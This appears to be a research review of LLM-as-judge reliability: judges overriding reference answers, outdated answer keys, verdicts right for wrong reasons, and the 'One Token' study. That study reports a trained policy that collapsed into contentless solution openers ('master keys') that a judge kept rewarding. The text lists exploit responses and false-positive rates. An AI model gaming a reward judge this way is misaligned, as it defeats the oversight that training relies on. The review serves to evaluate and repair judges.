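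Asking GPT-4o to reason before giving its verdict raised the gap to 66.2 points. Its accuracy with swapped references was therefore at most 33.8%, so it must have accepted at least 32% of the original answers against the reference, more than twice as many as before. The researchers read 50 cases in which reasoning had turned a correct verdict into a wrong one, and in all 50 the model had explicitly overruled the reference. In the Mowgli case, its output described the reference as incorrect, gave Shere Khan as the right answer, and rejected the candidate that matched the reference. With plausible swaps, however, reasoning reduced the gap from 22.0 to 17.8 points, and on PopQA it reduced the gap for both kinds of swap. GPT-4o seems to use its reasoning partly to check whether the reference could be true, which does the most harm when the reference is absurd.

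### Whether a judge should reject an absurd reference

A human examiner who found Bing Russell in the answer key would rightly suspect a mistake, so it seems unfair to count the same suspicion as a failure in a judge. Lee and colleagues reply that a judge's task is to follow the reference, whatever the judge believes. That definition is reasonable, but it doesn't show that a judge that fails this test would grade badly with a correct answer key.

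Absurdity in the swapped references explains much of the effect but not all of it. With plausible swaps, GPT-4o's accuracy on SciQ still fell from 99.1% to 77.1%, and it rejected 39.5% of the answers that matched the reference. The accuracy gap nearly vanished for many other judges. On PopQA with plausible swaps, it was below three points for every judge except GPT-4o and GPT-4.1.

Answer keys contain mistakes, sometimes many. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists examine 98 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions written by experts. The grader had rejected every answer that GPT-5.6-Sol gave to these questions. The physicists blamed the benchmark in 86 cases, the grader in four and the model in only eight. The share of faulty questions is much higher among these 98, where a strong model and the key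 disagreed most, than in the whole set, but the 86 still make up 43% of the 202 questions evaluated. Some of the 86 are ambiguous questions with no single right answer, so a judge could not grade them correctly by trusting either its memory or the key.

Some reference answers are simply wrong. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) checked 40 reference answers that GPT-4 had written for MT-Bench, an older conversation benchmark, and found that 15 had a wrong answer or invalid reasoning. One question asks for the area of the triangle with corners at (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (3, 3). The reference has a sign error and gives the area as 0 instead of 3, so a judge that follows it must reject every correct answer. Such errors can last for years because developers leave labels unchanged after release and copy them into later benchmarks, as *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response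 Theory* (2026) points out.

However, a judge that disagrees with the key is often wrong. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) examined multiple-choice cybersecurity questions on which at least half the models chose the same answer and the key gave a different one. Among 998 such questions, an automated check found the key correct in 653 (65.4%) and wrong in 238 (23.8%). In the rest, either the check was uncertain or both answers were wrong. A judge that sided with the models on these questions would therefore have been wrong far more often than right. The physics result points the other way, probably because its model was very strong and the questions were unusually hard to write well. How much to trust a key therefore depends on both the key and the judge, and developers can't decide it in advance for every dataset.

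A judge that accepts an answer only when it matches both the reference and the judge's own memory has one advantage in training. If the reference is wrong and the judge's memory is right, this judge rejects every attempt, so the policy learns nothing from the question. A judge that only compares attempts with the reference would reward any attempt that makes the same mistake, which is worse because the policy learns the wrong answer.

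### Facts that have changed

A judge's doubt about the reference is most harmful when the reference is right and the judge's knowledge is out of date. *When Benchmarks Age* (Jiang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the world's most populous country. The answer key of SelfAware, a 2023 benchmark, lists China, but the answer is now India. A judge with newer knowledge would be right to doubt that key. But if the developers correct the key to India and keep a judge trained on older text, the judge may reject correct answers because they conflict with its outdated knowledge.

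Jiang and colleagues searched the web for current answers to the time-sensitive questions in five benchmarks and found that between 24% and 64% of the reference answers were out of date by July 2025. These figures are probably too high. The search was right only 89.5% of the time in a manual check, and the 64% is for BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions on which even random answers would disagree with the reference only about half the time. Still, GPT-4o mini's answer matched the search and contradicted the reference on 17% to 24% of the time-sensitive questions, depending on the benchmark. A judge that followed those references would have marked these answers wrong.

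The swapped-reference study is mildly reassuring because judges followed the reference most on fast-changing facts, where their own knowledge is most likely to be out of date.

### Questions the judge cannot answer

Sometimes the judge was never right in the first place. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Competence, Not Accuracy*, model a judge without a reference as one that solves the question privately and accepts any candidate that agrees with its own solution. Let c be the chance that the judge's solution is right and k the number of possible answers. The judge accepts a correct candidate with probability c. It accepts a wrong one only if its own solution is wrong in the same way, which has probability (1 − c) / (k − 1) if its mistakes spread evenly over the wrong answers. Therefore

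J = c − (1 − c) / (k − 1).

On four-option questions, a judge that is right 70% of the time has a J of 0.6, and one that is right 25% of the time has a J of zero. With free-form answers, k is very large and J is close to c. If the judge and the policy tend to make the same mistakes, J is lower. The model leaves out quick checks, such as looking at the units, by which a judge can spot a wrong answer to a problem it could not solve.

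A correct reference should remove this dependence on c if the judge uses it. A judge that accepts an answer only if it matches both the reference and the judge's own solution would accept a fraction c of the correct answers and none of the wrong ones, so its J would again be c. On free-form questions, it would gain almost nothing from the reference, and it would reject correct answers to the questions it gets wrong. GPT-4o would have this problem if it treated every reference as it treated the swapped ones.

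*No Free Labels* tests this because it records which questions each judge could answer. Financial professionals wrote 160 questions with reference answers, and the researchers added the 40 MT-Bench questions with corrected references. Six models answered all 200, and experts labelled the 1,200 responses. Five of the models then judged single responses with no reference, with their own answer as the reference, and with a reference written by a person. The table gives Cohen's kappa with the experts for three of these judges.

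| Judge | Its own answer to the question | No reference | Own answer as reference | Human-written reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Correct | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o | Incorrect | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Correct | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Incorrect | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.69 |
| Phi-4 | Correct | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.67 |
| Phi-4 | Incorrect | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.56 |

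Only comparisons within a row are reliable, because the share of correct responses probably differs between questions a judge can and cannot answer. Without a human-written reference, the judges hardly agreed with the experts on questions the judges themselves had got wrong. With a reference, agreement rose sharply, so GPT-4o must have followed many references that contradicted its own answer. Its refusal to accept Bing Russell is therefore weak evidence of how it treats a correct answer to a hard finance question. Across all questions, the small model Qwen2.5-7B reached a kappa of 0.63 with a human-written reference, while GPT-4o reached 0.47 without one.

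Letting the judge write its own reference is no substitute for giving it one. *Do Before You Judge*, which proposes this method, reports that it helps when the judge's answer is right but hurts when that answer is wrong, because the judge then penalises correct answers for differing from its own. *S2J* (2025) finds that generative reward models often misjudge answers even to problems they can solve.

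A reference has to be correct, but it can come from a model. On the questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, Krumdick and colleagues compared several kinds of reference across all five judges. Kappa was 0.69 with human-written references and 0.61 with GPT-4o's own answers, which experts had confirmed as correct. It was 0.50 with a reference taken from an unrelated question, 0.46 with no reference, and only 0.21 with references that people had edited to contain a mistake. A subtly wrong reference was worse than none because the judges mostly followed it and rejected correct responses.

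GPT-4o sometimes did not follow false references. One such reference swapped the definitions of an annuity and an individual retirement account. Although the prompt stated that the reference was always correct, GPT-4o pointed out the mistake and accepted a correct response. This verdict is an error under the rule in the swapped-reference study, even though it agrees with the experts' labels. Any test that includes false references has to specify whether it measures how well the judge follows the reference or how well it identifies correct answers.

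### Trusting a match more than a mismatch

Even a correct reference may not list every acceptable answer. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) reports that judges given only a reference wrongly accepted five of 624 open-ended answers and wrongly rejected 66, mostly because the references were incomplete. The paper recommends trusting a match with the reference and looking up independent facts when the reference does not settle the matter. By contrast, when the science references were swapped, GPT-4o rejected 86% of the answers that matched them.

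References can also make judges worse when a question has many good answers. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) finds that a reference helped judges on questions with a single answer, but for news summaries, adding a correct reference summary cancelled most of the benefit of seeing the original article.

Looking up facts is slow and expensive in training, where a judge may grade millions of answers. A cheaper precaution is to let the judge flag a doubtful reference so that a person can check the question. The SimpleQA prompt doesn't offer this option. Its third verdict, "not attempted", is for answers that neither give nor contradict the reference, so a judge that doubts the reference "Bing Russell" can only show it by marking an answer wrong.

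## Correct verdicts reached for wrong reasons

An accuracy test can miss that a judge is grading from memory. It also counts a verdict as correct when the judge reached it by a lucky guess, by following a superficial cue such as length, or through its own mistake.

The fabricated answer about Carol's song says, "Writing and recording take 6 hours, and 1.5 / 6 = 25%." Its mistake is leaving the editing time out of the total. A judge might instead mark it incorrect for failing to convert 90 minutes into hours, even though the answer does convert them. This verdict would match the label and count as a success, but it wouldn't show that the judge can detect the actual mistake. The judge might make the same false complaint about the correct solution, 1.5 / 7.5 = 20%.

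When a judge has only two possible verdicts, luck can account for much of its score. A judge that can assess half the items in a balanced set and guesses on the rest will be right 75% of the time, and a third of its correct verdicts will be lucky guesses.

Two papers from February 2026 measure how often judges are right for reasons people would not give. Both study judges that choose the better of two responses by overall quality, without a reference answer.

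### Matching a judge's reasons with human ones

*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Alibaba's Qwen team, uses HelpSteer3, a dataset in which experts recorded which of two responses they preferred and why. For each of 1,000 pairs, GPT-5 split the experts' reasons into three to seven specific points and dropped vague remarks.

The judge being tested lists its five most important reasons before giving its verdict. A second language model then matches them with the human points and scores each match from 0 to 1. It can use each reason only once, so one broad statement cannot count toward several points. Rationale consistency is the highest total score that any such matching gives, divided by the number of human points and averaged over all pairs.

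One prompt asks for short advertisements for a game called Tips, with a "count limit" of 100. The experts preferred response B and made four points: A leaves out the name Tips, uses hashtags and exceeds 100 characters, while B leaves out the idea of playing in advance. OpenAI's o3 also chose B and gave three of the four points, for a score of 75%. The smaller o3-mini chose B as well but scored 0%, because the reasons it gave were that B had the heading "Under 100 Characters", used emoji and labelled its options clearly.

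The same contrast appeared across the 19 models tested. o3 and o3-mini had similar accuracy, but o3-mini's rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. Gemini 3 Flash came close to Gemini 3 Pro in accuracy but had much lower rationale consistency. Even the best models scored only about 0.4 on rationale consistency. Scores were nearly identical whether a Qwen model or DeepSeek-R1 did the matching (R² = 0.983).

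The score measures the share of the flaws people notice that the judge also finds, which is not quite the same as whether the judge's reasons are true. A score of 0.4 does not mean that 60% of the verdicts had bad reasons, because a judge that finds only the decisive flaw out of four listed points gets 0.25 for a sound verdict. The measure also ignores false reasons, so a judge that gives one true point and four invented ones scores the same as a judge that gives only the true point.

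The paper calls correct verdicts reached for wrong reasons "deceptive alignment". That term usually refers to a model that hides its real goals during training, and these experiments don't test for that.

### Rewarding reasons as well as verdicts

Wang and colleagues then trained judges with a reward that multiplies two numbers. The first is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one. The second is the average precision of the judge's reasons. They compute it by going down the judge's list and, at each reason that matches a human point, taking the share of reasons so far that matched. They then add up these shares and divide by the number of human points. The reward is therefore higher when matching reasons come before unmatched ones.

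One of the paper's examples shows how this can penalise a good reason. A user insists that "Geoffrey Hurd" admitted that Margaret Thatcher had hypnotized him. GPT-5's first, third and fourth reasons matched all three points on the human list. Its second reason was that one response turned to Geoffrey Howe and overlooked Douglas Hurd, probably the politician the user meant. One of the experts had also mentioned the name Douglas, but the extraction step discarded the remark as extraneous. In training, GPT-5's list would score (1 + 2/3 + 3/4) / 3 = 0.81 instead of 1, because the human list left out a sensible point.

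The reward worked well despite such gaps. The table compares it with a reward for correct verdicts alone.

| Judge and reward | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, verdict only | 83.6% | 70.0% |
| Qwen3-14B, verdict and reasons | 86.7% | 79.1% |
| Qwen3-30B, verdict only | 84.9% | 75.7% |
| Qwen3-30B, verdict and reasons | 87.1% | 82.0% |

The JudgeBench gains matter most for judging answers, because they show that training on human reasons for preferences helped with correctness too.

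Training on verdicts alone made the judge's reasons worse, lowering rationale consistency from 0.251 to 0.211, while rewarding both verdicts and reasons raised it to 0.372. The share of reasons that praised one response without comparing it to the other rose from 17.8% to 62.0% with the verdict-only reward and fell to 0.05% with the combined reward. On creative writing, which was outside the training data, the combined reward raised rationale consistency only slightly, from 0.239 to 0.253. Rewarding reasons alone also failed, because the judge began to give verdicts that contradicted its own reasons.

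The two 30-billion-parameter judges then supplied rewards for training a policy. On the creative-writing prompts of Arena Hard v2, a chatbot benchmark, the policy scored 69.1% when trained with the combined-reward judge and 62.0% when trained with the verdict-only judge. On the benchmark's hard prompts, it scored 21.2% and 19.1% respectively, with overlapping confidence intervals.

### Spurious correctness

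Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, count verdicts instead of points. They define spurious correctness as the share of a judge's correct verdicts whose reasons fail a check against a reference explanation:

S-Corr = correct verdicts with failing reasons / all correct verdicts.

In the paper's example, a user is upset about a failed presentation. The judge correctly prefers the comforting response to the clinical one, but justifies the choice by citing the comforting response's bullet points. The paper also reports a "fidelity score", the share of all verdicts that are correct and have reasons that pass. It equals accuracy × (1 − S-Corr), where S-Corr is the share of correct verdicts whose reasons fail.

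Gemini 3 Pro wrote the reference explanations. For HelpSteer3 it combined the experts' comments, and for two other benchmarks it had only the preferred response to work from. It also did the checking, by picking out the decisive points in each explanation and deciding whether the judge had named them. These are some of the results on HelpSteer3:

| Judge | Accuracy | Spurious correctness | Fidelity score |
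|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 78.1% | 5.6% | 73.7% |
| GPT-5, thinking | 76.0% | 11.7% | 67.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.4% | 12.4% | 68.6% |
| GPT-5, chat | 77.5% | 20.5% | 61.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 76.5% | 37.9% | 47.4% |
| Qwen3-14B | 74.1% | 40.0% | 44.5% |
| RRM-32B | 74.7% | 59.0% | 30.6% |

Gemini 3 Pro's result is not comparable with the rest because it graded its reasons against explanations it had written. The other judges differ widely in spurious correctness despite having similar accuracies. A judge that assessed half the pairs properly and guessed on the rest would have an accuracy of 75% and a spurious correctness of about 33%. RRM-32B, a model trained specifically as a judge, is far above that level, which suggests that it often relied on cues that correlate with human preferences. GPT-5 with thinking is far below it, so many of its verdicts counted as errors were probably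 reasoned disagreements with the experts rather than failed guesses.

The percentages depend heavily on the standard. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared judges' critiques with the human ones in HelpSteer3 and found that 26.1% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct verdicts came with flawed critiques, about twice the rate in *R-Align*. Lai and colleagues checked Gemini 3 Pro's decisions against those of human annotators and found good agreement (an F1 score of 0.90), but on only 53 verdicts, all by Qwen3-14B.

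### Whether the reasons predict results after training

To see whether this matters for training, Lai and colleagues trained a copy of Qwen3-8B with each of seven judges and averaged each policy's scores on eight benchmarks. Across the seven, this average correlated at 0.947 with the judge's fidelity score on HelpSteer3 and only 0.366 with its accuracy.

Much of that contrast comes from one judge, RRM-32B. It was slightly more accurate than Qwen3-14B, but the policy trained with it got worse on the benchmarks even as the policy's reward kept rising. Without RRM-32B, the correlations computed from the published scores are 0.90 for the fidelity score and 0.81 for accuracy. The remaining six judges are all versions of Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, so their results are not independent evidence.

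A comparison of two judges trained from Qwen3-8B is more convincing. One was rewarded for each correct verdict, and the other only when its reasons also passed the check. Their accuracies on HelpSteer3 were nearly equal, at 72.9% and 73.1%, but their fidelity scores were 40.4% and 47.8%. Policies trained with the first judge averaged 57.6, and those trained with the second averaged 59.7. Using the untrained Qwen3-8B as the judge gave 58.1, which is better than the judge trained on verdicts alone. Sound reasons therefore seem to make a judge more useful for training, beyond its accuracy, though there were too few training runs to tell by how much.

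Verdict-only training also raised the larger judge's spurious correctness from 40.0% to 46.9%, while its accuracy rose from 74.1% to 75.5%. The smaller judge's spurious correctness on HelpSteer3 hardly changed. *RightDiff* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found a larger effect with a different method and reference reasons from another model. Spurious correctness rose from 10.8% to 22.5%, and accuracy rose from 74.5% to 75.1%. When the reward also depended on the reasons, spurious correctness fell to 4.6% and accuracy reached 77.7%.

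### Reasons that match and reasons that are true

All these studies treat a list of human or model-written reasons as the standard. Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Justification*, object that a reason can differ from the reference and still be valid, or resemble it while relying on an unsupported claim. Their method instead checks the judge's reasons against the two responses, scoring whether the cited evidence appears there, whether the reasons cover the important issues, and whether the verdict follows from them. It needs no reference reasons, but language models still do the checking.

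They also edited one response in each of 1,000 pairs to change an important issue, then checked whether the judge's reasons changed too. Their training raised the share of updated assessments from 64.5% to 88.9% for a judge based on Llama 3.1 8B. This is a better test than matching lists because a judge that repeats stock criticisms will fail it.

Sun and colleagues acknowledge that even a true and relevant reason may not have produced the verdict. A judge could pick the longer response because of its length and then find a real error in the other one. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026), which studies after-the-fact justification by LLM judges, cites work by Turpin and colleagues in which models answered questions using hidden cues that they left out of their written reasoning.

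### What would have to be measured for answers

A judge of mathematical answers has only two verdicts to choose from, so it can guess as easily as a judge of preferences can. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* reports that models solving competition problems, by contrast, very seldom reach a correct answer through invalid reasoning, because there are so many possible answers.

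A judge is less likely to be right by luck when it has a reference answer. GPT-OSS-120B had a spurious correctness of 37.9% on preferences, but it scored 95.85% on VerifyBench, where it had a reference. If its errors there were failed guesses between two verdicts, about as many guesses would have succeeded, and only about 4% of its correct verdicts were lucky. Superficial cues could account for more, and accuracy alone cannot show how many.

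The closest measurements come from mathematical proofs, which a judge has to check for errors. *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a set of 888 model-written proofs in which experts located any errors. It scores judges both on the verdict alone and on the verdict and explanation together. When the explanation also had to be right, the share of invalid proofs correctly rejected was 12.3 percentage points lower on average. For GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting, it fell from 73.3% to 55.1%, so about a quarter of its correct rejections had wrong or incomplete reasons. Its score on valid proofs did not change.

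Strictness probably explains part of this. GPT-5.5 also rejected 21% of the valid proofs, nearly always because it treated a harmless omission or choice of notation as a serious error. A judge that does this will reject some invalid proofs for the same harmless faults. Claude Opus 4.8 rejected far fewer invalid proofs, 37.9%, but gave the right reason for almost all of those rejections.

Training a judge on its verdicts has the same weakness for proofs as for preferences. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) point out in *DeepSeekMath-V2* that a proof judge can earn full reward by giving a flawed proof the right score while inventing the flaws it reports. They added a second model that checks whether the reported flaws exist, and included its score in the reward. The average quality of the judge's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no change in the accuracy of its scores. However, the same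 checking model that supplied this part of the reward also measured the quality.

Fabricated answers would suit a similar test of answer judges, because a developer can record each error when inserting it. *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (2026) inserts known errors to test a judge that audits reasoning about software vulnerabilities, where no labels for reasoning errors exist. In a verification set, each wrong answer would need a note of how it differs from the reference, such as a different value, the wrong unit or a missing part. A rejection would count only if the judge named that difference, and an acceptance only if the judge had found the right final answer and given a valid reason why it matches the reference.

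Many judges output only a verdict, with no reasoning to check. Developers could test these judges with paired edits. In the answer about Carol's song, a developer would change 6 hours to 7.5 and 25% to 20%, correct the description of the total, and leave the rest unchanged. A judge that had detected the real mistake should now accept the answer, while one that had objected to the units would probably reject it again.

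Developers would then need training runs to learn whether the stricter score is worth the extra effort. They would have to train the same policy separately with several answer judges that have equal static accuracy but different shares of well-founded verdicts.

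## Answers with nothing in them: the "One Token" study

Training runs can also expose errors that nobody thought to put in a verification set. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a failed run that trained Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 questions. The much larger Qwen2.5-72B supplied the rewards by comparing each response with a reference answer. The policy's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, and the judge kept accepting them. When the researchers gave the finished policy 5,000 new questions, 94% of its responses were one short phrase that would normally introduce a solution, with no solution after it. Nearly all the rest were similar phrases. The judge accepted about 90% of these responses.

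The opener probably earned more reward than honest attempts did. On the multi-subject exam questions that Su and colleagues collected, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 15.0% of the answers that Qwen2.5-7B gave before any training. Zhao and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-72B accepted the bare opener on 67.0% of the same questions. The prompts differed slightly, and the failed run used other questions, but the gap is so wide that training would almost certainly favour the opener. The run's small penalty for drifting away from the original model did not prevent the collapse.

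### Why plausible wrong answers miss the failure

A judge can compare a fabricated wrong answer with the reference. If the reference answer for Carol's song is 20% and the candidate answer is 25%, the judge only has to detect that they differ. When a response contains no answer, the judge has to detect that the answer is missing, and a judge that is good at the first task may not be good at the second.

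Zhao and colleagues' results show that a judge can reject most ordinary wrong answers and still accept most contentless ones. Qwen2.5-72B scored 94.30% on VerifyBench, where half the answers are wrong, so its false-positive rate there was at most 11.4%, the rate if all its errors were false positives. On GSM8K, it accepted 87.6% of contentless responses. For Llama 3 70B, the corresponding figures are at most 15% and 83.4%.

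Sampled answers are unlikely to reveal the failure either, because a model working on a problem seldom stops after the opening words. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, a small policy gave 174,760 responses before reinforcement learning, and only 19 fell into any of 14 types of empty or manipulative response. At that rate, a set of 2,000 sampled answers would have about a one-in-five chance of containing any such response.

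### Ten responses and twelve judges

The test used ten responses: a blank space, three punctuation marks, two English phrases that introduce a line of reasoning, and a one-word heading in four languages. Zhao and colleagues call them "master keys". They paired each one with 18,252 questions from five datasets and gave twelve judges the question, the response and the reference answer. The standard prompt included an instruction to answer NO if the solution was unclear or incomplete. None of the responses contains an answer, so every acceptance is a false positive and the test needs no human labels.

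The table gives the average false-positive rate over the ten responses for six of the judges. AIME is a competition for strong high-school students, and NaturalReasoning has open-ended questions from many fields.

| Judge | Multi-subject exams | NaturalReasoning | GSM8K | MATH | AIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 66.2% | 76.6% | 83.4% | 87.7% | 89.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 51.4% | 62.3% | 87.6% | 78.7% | 54.0% |
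| GPT-4o | 10.4% | 20.2% | 21.5% | 17.5% | 3.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.0% | 15.2% | 12.8% | 22.1% | 3.9% |
| o1 | 0.9% | 4.8% | 17.6% | 6.3% | 0.4% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.7% | 2.6% | 4.7% | 25.6% | 28.2% |

On the multi-subject exams, o1 and Claude 4 accepted few contentless responses. But Claude 4 accepted more than a quarter of such responses on MATH and AIME, and it accepted the blank space on 57.7% of MATH problems. A developer who tested it only on the exam questions would have missed this.

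The exact wording matters as much as the dataset. On GSM8K, GPT-4o accepted one punctuation mark 0.3% of the time and a phrase that introduces a worked solution 53.6% of the time. Blocking the ten known responses would not be enough, because others are easy to find. Zhao and colleagues searched about 1.5 million short texts for ones similar in meaning to three of the English responses and tested six of the closest. On GSM8K, GPT-4o accepted these six 26.3% of the time on average, slightly more often than the original ten.

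### Whether the judge solves the question itself

Zhao and colleagues suggest that large judges tend to solve the question themselves and compare the reference with their own solution instead of with the response. They occasionally saw Claude 4 do this. Such a judge will accept a blank space whenever its own solution matches the reference.

Judges cannot be doing this all the time, because they would then also accept most fabricated answers to questions they can solve, and their VerifyBench scores rule that out. The explanation is more plausible for responses that give no answer, where the judge may use its own answer instead. Lee and colleagues found related behavior when they swapped the reference answers, as some judges then graded partly from what they already knew.

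The first evidence is the effect of model size. Among seven Qwen2.5 models, the false-positive rate was lowest at 0.5 billion parameters, high at 1.5 and 3 billion, low at 7 and 14 billion, and high again at 32 and 72 billion. Zhao and colleagues propose that the smallest model rejects anything that doesn't literally match the reference answer, the next two accept loose resemblances, the middle ones compare carefully, and the largest solve the problem themselves. This is weak evidence, because one could account for almost any curve with a separate explanation for each stretch. The pattern may also be peculiar to Qwen2.5. Llama 3 accepted 76.9% of contentless responses at 8 billion parameters and 80.6% at 70 billion, so the paper's advice to prefer mid-sized judges does not apply to that family.

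Removing the question from the prompt is a better test, since a judge cannot solve a question it does not see. Another experiment had the judge reason before its verdict and took the majority of five verdicts. These are the average false-positive rates in mathematics:

| Judge | Prompt | GSM8K | MATH | AIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | Standard | 87.6% | 78.7% | 54.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Without the question | 0.0% | 2.8% | 0.0% |
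| Qwen2.5-72B | Reasoning and voting | 95.5% | 81.0% | 38.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Standard | 12.8% | 22.1% | 3.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Without the question | 0.7% | 6.1% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Reasoning and voting | 87.6% | 51.6% | 4.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | Standard | 79.1% | 85.6% | 82.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | Reasoning and voting | 77.9% | 42.5% | 7.9% |

Removing the question almost eliminated false positives in mathematics. For Qwen2.5-72B, the rate fell from 51.4% to 4.9% on the multi-subject exams, but only from 62.3% to 50.1% on NaturalReasoning. Most of the false positives on NaturalReasoning must therefore have another cause.

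Zhao and colleagues present reasoning and voting as a defence that often fails. Over all five datasets, it lowered the rate at which Qwen2.5-72B accepted contentless responses from 66.8% to 50.9%, but raised the rate for Qwen2.5-7B from 12.6% to 40.4%. The results also bear on why judges accept these responses, because a judge that writes out its reasoning has room to solve the problem itself. With reasoning, all three judges in the table accepted the most contentless responses on GSM8K, the easiest dataset, and the fewest on AIME, the hardest. Qwen2.5-7B's rate rose from 12.8% to 87.6% on GSM8K but hardly changed on AIME, where it would seldom find the answer. Llama 3 8B accepted 77.9% on GSM8K, and the closely related Llama 3.1 8B solved 82% of those problems in the experiment by Laddha and colleagues. These results are roughly what one would expect if the judges solved the problem and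 ignored the response.

The explanation is much weaker for judges that answer immediately. Llama 3 8B accepted 82.0% of contentless responses on AIME when it could output only one word, and it can't have solved most of those problems in one word. Some models might recall the answers from training. Gupta and Joshi cite a test in which a Qwen2.5 mathematics model, given the first 60% of each problem in MATH-500, reconstructed the rest in 54.6% of cases. But Llama 3.1 8B did so in only 3.8%, and the Llama judges accept the most contentless responses.

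A later result is even harder to explain by self-solving. When Zhao and colleagues removed the question, Qwen2.5-7B accepted one of the openers on 12.1% of MATH problems. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* also left out the question but used a different prompt, and the same model accepted the same opener on 86% of 471 maths problems. Self-solving probably accounts for many, but not all, of the false positives when a judge reasons about problems it can solve. A direct test would pair contentless responses with wrong references. A judge that compares the reference with its own solution should reject nearly all of these responses.

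Zhao and colleagues recommend leaving the question out when grading mathematics. How well this works depends on the prompt, and it makes ordinary answers harder to grade, because without the question a judge cannot determine whether a bare number like "6.79" needs a unit.

### Training a judge on first sentences

The more general fix is to train the judge on responses with no content. Zhao and colleagues started with the 160,000 examples that Su and colleagues used to train their 7-billion-parameter judge. They sampled 20,000 of the questions, had GPT-4o mini write a step-by-step solution to each, kept only the first sentence and labelled it as wrong. For a question about the yearly premium on property insured for 120,000 yuan at a rate of 5%, the sentence they kept was only a statement that the first step is to identify the insured amount. The new examples include none of the ten test responses.

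The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models on the combined 180,000 examples and called the resulting models Master-RM. The 7-billion-parameter version accepted 0.1% of contentless responses on average, and at most 2.9% for any one response on any dataset. For the 32-billion-parameter version, those figures were 0.8% and 5.4%. The smaller model and its training data are public on Hugging Face's *Master-RM* page.

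The added sentences explain only part of the improvement. The judge by Su and colleagues, which has the same base model and the same 160,000 examples without the 20,000 additions, already accepted only 1.1% of contentless responses on average, against 12.6% for the base model. The specialised judges used their own prompt, which may explain some of that difference. The additions helped most on NaturalReasoning, where the average fell from 5.2% to 0.7% and the worst case from 11.5% to 2.9%. Qwen2.5-72B labelled the original 160,000 examples, although it accepts two-thirds of contentless responses itself. The judge trained on those labels still rejects nearly all such responses, perhaps because most of the answers Qwen2.5-72B labelled were real attempts.

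The repair did not make the judge noticeably worse at ordinary grading. Master-RM-7B scored 94.45% on VerifyBench and 84.40% on the hard set, while the judge by Su and colleagues scored 95.00% and 82.50%.

But this test used fixed responses, and the paper does not show a policy training successfully against Master-RM. A policy might find an exploit that does not resemble the first sentence of a solution. Zhao and colleagues mention phrases from the end of a solution, such as a claim to have checked the result. Gupta and Joshi describe a study led by Li in which judges fine-tuned to reject one set of tokens still accepted newly discovered ones 8.75% to 31% of the time. The repair probably has to be repeated as new failures turn up.

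### Agreement with GPT-4o

Zhao and colleagues also compared Master-RM's judgments with GPT-4o's on 2,500 responses by Qwen2.5-7B to show that Master-RM still grades well, and found a Cohen's kappa of 0.91. They describe GPT-4o as a widely accepted "golden standard" for such judges, although it accepted 14.6% of contentless responses in their own test.

The practice was common. *Omni-MATH* (2024), a benchmark of olympiad problems, rated its Omni-Judge by how often it agreed with GPT-4o. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) used GPT-4o to label the answers it tested other verifiers on, and justified this by citing a kappa of 0.93 between GPT-4o and human annotators.

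That justification is reasonable for ordinary answers. Five of the researchers behind Master-RM labelled 500 of the 2,500 responses without help from language models, and GPT-4o and Master-RM-7B each had a kappa of 0.90 with their majority verdict. The kappa of 0.91 therefore shows that the repaired judge handles real attempts about as well as GPT-4o does. But it is not evidence that the repair worked, because Qwen2.5-72B, the judge that rewarded the collapsed policy, has a kappa of 0.89 with GPT-4o on the same responses.

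Scoring judges by their agreement with GPT-4o would penalize the better judge on contentless responses. GPT-4o accepted the promise to work through the problem on 53.6% of GSM8K questions, while Master-RM-7B rejected it every time. If GPT-4o's verdicts were the labels, Master-RM-7B would have an accuracy of only 46.4% and a kappa of zero.

Replacing GPT-4o with human annotators solves this only if both the annotators and the judge grade responses with no content. *DocScope* (2026), a benchmark on long documents, compared candidate judges with human annotators on 150 instances. Every candidate reached a kappa above 0.91, and the benchmark adopted Qwen3.6-Plus. This is a sensible way to choose a judge for scoring genuine attempts to answer, but it would not be enough for a judge that supplies rewards, because a policy in training can drift towards responses that no ordinary benchmark contains.

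### Newer judges

GPT-4o, Claude 4 and Qwen2.5 are old models, and some newer ones don't share the flaw. *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, from November 2026, audited two open models released that year on 471 maths problems, using one response for each of its 14 response types. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B accepted a single symbol on 84.7% of the problems, while Qwen3.8-27B accepted each of the 14 responses on at most 1.5%.

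Both models had the same prompt, which told the judge to reject nonsensical answers and left out the question, so neither model could have been solving the questions. Qwen3.6 failed despite these two precautions. Its reasoning mode was switched off, so it might do better with reasoning.

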